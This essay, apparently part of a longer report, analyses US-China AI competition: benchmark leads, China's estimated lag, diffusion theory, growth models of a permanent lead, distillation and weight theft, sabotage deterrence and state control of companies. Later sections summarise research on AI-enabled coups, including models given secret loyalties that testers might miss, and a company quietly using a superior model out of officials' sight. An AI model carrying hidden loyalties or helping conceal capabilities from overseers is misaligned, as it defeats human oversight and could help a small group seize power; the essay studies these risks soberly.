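On chips, the companies and the government clearly disagreed, but H200 buyers pulled back when Beijing told them to. Moonshot's case suggests how much developers still want Nvidia's hardware. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s China Spy Fallout Deepens* reports that documents filed with Chinese regulators recorded a $64.8 million contract, which Moonshot signed in August, to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. Moonshot disputes the documents, which no longer mentioned the company after Bloomberg asked about them.

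Even here, the companies got some of what they wanted, because the government later let in some Nvidia H200s. It may have listened to their complaints, or it may have decided that domestic chipmakers could not yet meet demand. Those chipmakers held 41 per cent of the Chinese market for AI accelerators by May, according to an estimate by the research firm IDC. AI companies also do not all have the same interest. Alibaba designs its own AI chips, so a policy that keeps Nvidia out leaves it with less computing power but also removes a competitor.

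The travel limits fit less well with the idea that the state is accommodating because it needs talent. They make it harder for companies to recruit and keep researchers, so few employers are likely to have wanted them. A government that fears losing its experts can offer them better conditions or stop them from leaving, and China appears to be doing both.

Some of the companies' influence may be hidden. American firms have to report their lobbying, and Anthropic's disputes with the government produced hundreds of pages of court records. If a Chinese founder persuades a minister to drop a proposal, the public may never hear of it. Companies may also avoid asking for things they expect officials to refuse, so having few open conflicts does not prove that they are content. Cases that become public, such as Ma's and Manus's, are more likely to be those in which the state used force.

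Competition among Chinese developers also weakens each company's position. The government can choose between DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and several others, so it could do without any one of them. A company far ahead of the rest would be much harder to replace. In most countries this would strengthen its bargaining position, but in China it might invite closer control. The Cairo Review's first condition for tougher measures is that a company becomes indispensable while resisting the state's guidance. Even then, according to the Review, Beijing would probably begin with stricter licences, more party officials inside the company and compulsory access to its models, and would take formal ownership only if those failed.

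## How long a lead in AI lasts

The Chinese government might tighten its control over a developer that pulled far ahead of the rest, but developers anywhere have seldom stayed far ahead for long. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures progress in AI, combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. By June 2026, 17 other models had taken first place and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

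A company can lead for longer than any of its models by releasing a better one before a competitor does. OpenAI led the index for seven months, from April to November 2025, with o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in succession, though no single model led for much more than two months. A country's lead can last longer still. Epoch AI found that every top-scoring model since 2023 came from the United States, even though first place kept passing from one American company to another.

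Nobody has a comparable index of how long a researcher's knowledge stays valuable. A researcher who leaves a company knows details of its next model that competitors may work out within months, but her judgement about which experiments are worth running could stay valuable for years, and she can take it elsewhere. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, whose Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead in February 2024. The founders had left OpenAI before GPT-4 existed, so they can't have copied it, but they had helped to build its predecessors.

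Epoch's index counts any higher score as a change of leader, however small the gap. In June 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with a margin of error of several points. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a rival ranking, put Fable 5 four points ahead of the next model that month but noted that it was unavailable because of the export order. The best model anyone could use was the older Claude Opus 4.8.

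Public rankings also leave out models that a company keeps for itself or for chosen customers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested models on building attacks from known software flaws. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent, while GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, scored 41 per cent. A company that stopped releasing its best models could be much further ahead than outsiders realised.

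### How far behind China is

Researchers estimate how long a lead in AI lasts from past gaps. They take a new Chinese model and find out when an American model first performed as well. Using this method, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

Estimates of how long a lead in AI lasts depend heavily on the test used. One example is GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared it with American models overall and on hacking tasks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), by the programmer yaroslavvb, used Artificial Analysis's ranking instead. Readers can calculate another estimate from the scores Epoch publishes.

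| Test | American model that GLM-5.2 roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| CAISI's hacking tests | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 4 months |
| CAISI's tests overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | about 6 months |
| Epoch's index | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | about 7 months |

Even on one index, the estimated lag depends on the method of comparison. GLM-5.2's score on Epoch's index falls between those of GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and using GPT-5 Pro as the comparison would make the lag eight months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth curve to each country's results and compare the curves, because companies release new models only every few weeks or months.

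Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a record low of 3 per cent in October, based on a test called LiveBench, on which a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model 83.4. But once a test becomes too easy, the percentage gap shrinks even if the models are no closer in ability. On one school mathematics test, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and the best American model 100. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private so that developers cannot train on it, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

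An essay on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Its data are imperfect, and private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run the models badly.

The gap between American and Chinese models seems to have widened in late 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), because American companies had released stronger models. By late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best American one 65, although a recent change in method accounts for some of the difference. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI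 ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projects that the lag could reach nine months, while 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, also from November, puts it at six and a half. Six to nine months is probably the best estimate of the lag in general ability.

Catching up may take longer than the measured lag. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, were four months, or 8 points, behind the frontier in early 2026. It also calculates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a developer that improved at that pace would need about seven months to gain 8 points. The four-month and seven-month figures can differ because progress comes in jumps.

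American policy partly depends on these numbers. In his essay on pacing, Dario Amodei wrote that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. A seven-month lead would then allow a pause of at most seven months. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the researcher Qian reported asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. If officials always want a larger lead first, they will never slow down.

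### Inventing a technology and using it

A country that builds its best models six months after its rival might still gain more from AI. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise by adopting a general-purpose technology throughout the economy, rather than by inventing it or dominating the new industry that makes it. Electricity, for instance, raised productivity only after factories in many industries had reorganised around it, which took decades. To do this well, a country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local uses, not just a few brilliant laboratories.

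Ding studies three industrial revolutions. In explaining Britain's rise in the first, Ding gives more weight to the spread of iron machinery across many trades than to cotton, which other accounts often emphasise. France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and repair the machines. In the second, Germany dominated synthetic dyes and led in much of chemistry, yet the United States became the leading economy. Ding's explanation is that American industry, helped by a large pool of mechanical engineers, adopted machine tools and standard parts more widely. In the third, Japanese companies took about half of the world's chip market in the 1980s, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. It did not, because, Ding argues, the United States trained more software engineers and spread computers through more of its economy.

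If Ding is right, the rankings measure the wrong thing. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), published by a commission that advises the US Congress on China, warns that American companies have a narrow lead in capability but could lose the contest for users, because Chinese developers publish their models and charge much less. However, a Brazilian company that uses a Chinese model raises Brazil's productivity more than China's. Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies through its own economy than at inventing them. American companies still earn far more, too. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

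Three cases is a small sample, and each has other explanations. Britain had cheap coal, the United States had a huge home market, and Japan suffered a financial crash and had an ageing population. Adoption and invention are also hard to separate, because a country is often early to adopt what its own firms invented.

The theory also describes economic growth over decades, but some uses of a technology do not need wide adoption. The United States needed only a few factories and aircraft to use the atomic bomb. AI could also be an exception if models did the work of the engineers who adapt a technology to each industry, because a shortage of engineers would then matter less. And companies can adopt a closed model only if its owner and the owner's government allow it, as foreign customers of Fable 5 found out in June.

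### The argument for a permanent lead

Some writers on AI expect a leader's advantage to come much faster than Ding's theory allows, and to last. Their argument has four premises:

- AI speeds up AI research.
- Faster growth turns a small lead into a large one.
- The leader converts the large lead into military or economic dominance.
- Rivals can't recover.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called an advantage large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". A permanent one would be lock-in.

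MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue for the first premise in detail in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The world's human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, because scientists take a long time to train. They estimate that developers use 4.5 times more computing power each year to train a leading model, that better algorithms make this computing three times more effective, and that improvements after the main training add another factor of three. Together, these increase effective training compute more than thirtyfold a year. Companies also keep buying chips to run the models. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would therefore grow at closer to the AI rate than the human one. They expect this to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, with the largest gains in subjects like mathematics and computer science,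 which need few slow experiments.

The second premise depends on the kind of growth. Let x be a developer's capability. Under exponential growth, capability rises in proportion to its current level:

dx/dt = kx

If one developer's capability starts at 1 and another's at 1.1, and both grow by the same factor in any given period, the second developer stays 10 per cent ahead. If capability doubles every year, that lead is about 50 days.

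Suppose instead that a more capable AI is also better at improving itself, so that growth accelerates:

dx/dt = x²

The solution is x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t), where x₀ is the starting level. A small lead now becomes enormous.

| Time | Follower | Leader | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.4 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 9.2 | 83% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 110 | 1,000% |

In the equation, the leader's capability becomes infinite shortly after time 0.9. This is impossible, so the equation must stop applying before then. It also assumes that both developers turn capability into progress equally well, that neither runs short of chips, data or electricity, and that neither copies from or interferes with the other.

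In the model, the follower is always 0.09 time units behind the leader, however large the difference in capability becomes. The leader reaches a level of 5 at time 0.71 and the follower at 0.80, while the leader reaches 110 at 0.90 and the follower at 0.99. If one unit is five years, the delay is about five and a half months. Growth alone therefore never makes the lead permanent. To make it permanent, the leader would have to use those months to stop the follower.

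Diminishing returns would instead shrink a lead in percentage terms. Suppose each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so that growth follows dx/dt = √x. By the time the follower has grown from 1 to 36, a leader that started at 1.1 has reached only 36.6, and its advantage has shrunk from 10 per cent to less than 2 per cent. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much AI's contribution to research improves AI itself.

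### What the evidence of 2026 supports

AI has clearly begun to help with AI research, but its effect on the pace of progress is much less clear. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its own pace, even though Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development in August. Even if Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly, and people took as long as before over the rest, a project would still take 74 per cent of the original time, making the company about 35 per cent faster. Claude would have to do half of the work instantly to double the company's speed.

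Chips set another limit, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. A company that added a million automated researchers but no chips would mostly have a longer queue of experiments. Research in other fields has also had diminishing returns. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found in 2020 that keeping chips improving at their usual rate took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI could overcome this by supplying researchers faster than ideas get harder to find, but nobody knows whether it will.

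Epoch's index has risen in a straight line since September 2024. On such a scale, equal steps usually multiply the odds of solving a task by equal amounts. On CAISI's version, every 400 points multiply them by ten. A straight line is therefore closer to exponential growth, under which a lead keeps its size, than to explosive growth. The rate jumped from 6 points a year to 14 when companies introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer. Progress has been steady since then, whereas dx/dt = x² predicts a rate that keeps rising. However, the data may be too early to show much, since the leader's advantage only doubles in the first half of the period in the table above.

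The second premise has even less support so far, at least between American companies. Leads of individual models became shorter after GPT-4, and several companies kept catching up. The gap with China may now be widening, but Tom's Hardware attributes this to tighter chip controls and better defences against copying, not to AI that improves itself. The United States has about 16 times China's computing power for AI, by 80,000 Hours' estimate, but its lead is still only six or seven months.

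A lead of a few months can still matter a great deal for a particular ability. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in July, British and American testers also tested models on 41 known flaws in a web browser's software. The best American models gained full control of the program in about 20 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. An intelligence agency with exclusive use of the American models would have had a weapon that its rivals lacked.

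A follower can do harm without the best model, so a leader in AI would have to defend itself against last year's models as well as exploit its own. In tests, Kimi K3 completed a whole attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3 in October to turn Mozilla's published security fixes for its Firefox browser into working attacks, at a cost of about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

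To dominate another great power, a country would need far more than better software. The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons for four years and won few concessions with it. A country with much better AI would face rivals that already had nuclear weapons, and it would have to find and disable nearly all of those weapons at once. If it tried and missed a few submarines, it could lose several cities. It might prefer to wait while AI-designed factories and weapons made it stronger, but factories take time to build, and its rivals would use that time to catch up.

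### Theft, copying and sabotage

The growth equations leave out what rivals can take from each other. The most common method is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. In September, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this aggressively, and Anthropic then strengthened its defences. Developers also hide the reasoning that a model produces before its answer, because a competitor can learn more from the reasoning than from the answer. Distillation copies what the leader's model can already do, so it cannot easily put a follower in front, but it makes staying close much cheaper.

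Even quick copying might not let a follower keep up if growth became explosive. Suppose the follower in the table could copy everything the leader had, with a delay of 0.05 time units. At time 0.9 the follower would be at about 17 instead of 10, but the leader would still be at 110.

Theft of the weights is a more serious threat to the leader. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a cheap portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a small cluster can run it afterwards. If the model could do AI research, the thief could use it as a team of automated researchers. The leader would still have more chips for its own automated researchers, so a theft would narrow the lead but not necessarily end it.

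A rival that could not copy or steal the leader's technology might attack the project developing it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states already have good reason to sabotage any project that seems likely to give another country a decisive advantage. They could begin with cyberattacks on a training run and, in an extreme case, bomb the data centres. The paper compares the resulting standoff to nuclear deterrence and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

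The comparison is imperfect because everyone recognises a nuclear attack, while progress in AI happens inside buildings and has no agreed point at which it becomes intolerable. A government that misjudged a rival's AI as badly as the Central Intelligence Agency misjudged the Soviet bomb might act too late, or start a war over a model that would not have been decisive. Still, the leader in AI would have to expect some interference, and every month spent on repairs or security would shorten its lead.

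### Whether a government would allow it

A company that leads in AI may not be free to use its advantage, because it is subject to a government. *AI Researchers Don't Understand the State*, a post on LessWrong, criticizes people in the field for describing the future as a game between companies, with governments "part of the scenery". Many researchers join a company they trust because they hope it will win the race. To keep the world safe afterwards, the winner would have to prevent everyone else from building dangerous AI, which would mean controlling every government on earth. The post questions whether governments would let a company do that.

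The state's power over companies is a strong objection to the idea that a company could take over by itself. Anthropic had no way to resist the export order in June, and officials would have a much better reason to act against a company that was visibly about to become more powerful than the state. The company would also need electricity, chips and staff, all within reach of the police.

But the objection assumes that officials would notice in time. In June they learned from Amazon about the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. A company could use a far better model only for its own research, and outsiders would see little sign of it except high electricity use. If growth did become explosive, most of the change would come at the very end. In the table, the leader takes 0.8 time units to get from 1.1 to 9.2 and only another 0.1 to reach 110. A legislature that began hearings at 0.8 would probably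 not finish them by 0.9.

It also assumes that the government acts as a whole and in the public interest. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar challenge this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on crowds. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group might no longer need anyone else's consent. The group could be the leaders of an AI company or a president and his closest advisers.

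They describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally. A developer could give a model a secret loyalty that testers might not find and that the model would keep when the army or the civil service adopted it. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that was exceptionally good at planning, persuasion or hacking. They recommend outside audits for hidden loyalties, rules that make military AI obey the law instead of an individual, and access to the strongest models for several branches of government, so each can check the others.

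The risk of a coup also bears on Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. The department did not want a supplier's preferences built into a military model, which is a reasonable concern given the risk of secret loyalties. But a model that refuses unlawful orders is one of the few substitutes for a soldier who would refuse them. A contract for "all lawful uses" does not settle who decides, during a crisis, whether an order is lawful. Neither the department nor Anthropic was planning a coup, and no army yet relies on AI enough for one to be carried out without people. The risk depends on how much work governments hand over to AI in the next few years and on how many suppliers they use.

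Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worries about a different loss of control, in which a government keeps full authority over every company in its territory but still cannot stop dangerous AI because too many people elsewhere could build it. He proposes preserving the option to stop it by moving all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and banning training above a set amount of computing, with inspectors from rival states checking compliance. He lists 15 ways this could become impossible and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

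| Development | How reversible, in Barnett's judgement |
|---|---|
| AI companies gain political influence | reversible |
| states refuse international inspection | reversible |
| chips spread to too many places to track | difficult |
| society comes to depend on AI | difficult |
| better algorithms make training cheap | almost impossible |
| someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model | almost impossible |

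The influence of companies is among the easier problems on this list because a government can recover from bad lobbying by passing a better law, whereas it cannot make researchers forget a better algorithm. Estimates of how fast algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If a dangerous model took 100,000 chips to train today, it would take a single chip in about ten and a half years at the slower rate and in less than three at the faster one. This ignores practical limits such as memory, and neither trend is likely to continue unchanged for so long, but the falling need for chips is why Barnett wants governments to restrict some research as well as chips. Restrictions on research would be hard to enforce, since the NSA could not control what a few dozen academic cryptographers published in the 1970s and there are far more AI researchers.

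The fear of lock-in and Barnett's fear also call for opposite remedies. Copying and theft make a lead harder to keep, but they also spread dangerous abilities to people no government can supervise. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and the chip industry distributed across democratic countries, and frontier models available to many parties, so that nobody can monopolise them, while Barnett wants the chips gathered in as few places as possible. Monitored data centres in several countries might satisfy both, since no single government or company could use all of them. But China and the United States would have to admit each other's inspectors, including to military sites, and the Soviet Union refused a similar demand in 1946, when it was behind the United States in nuclear weapons.
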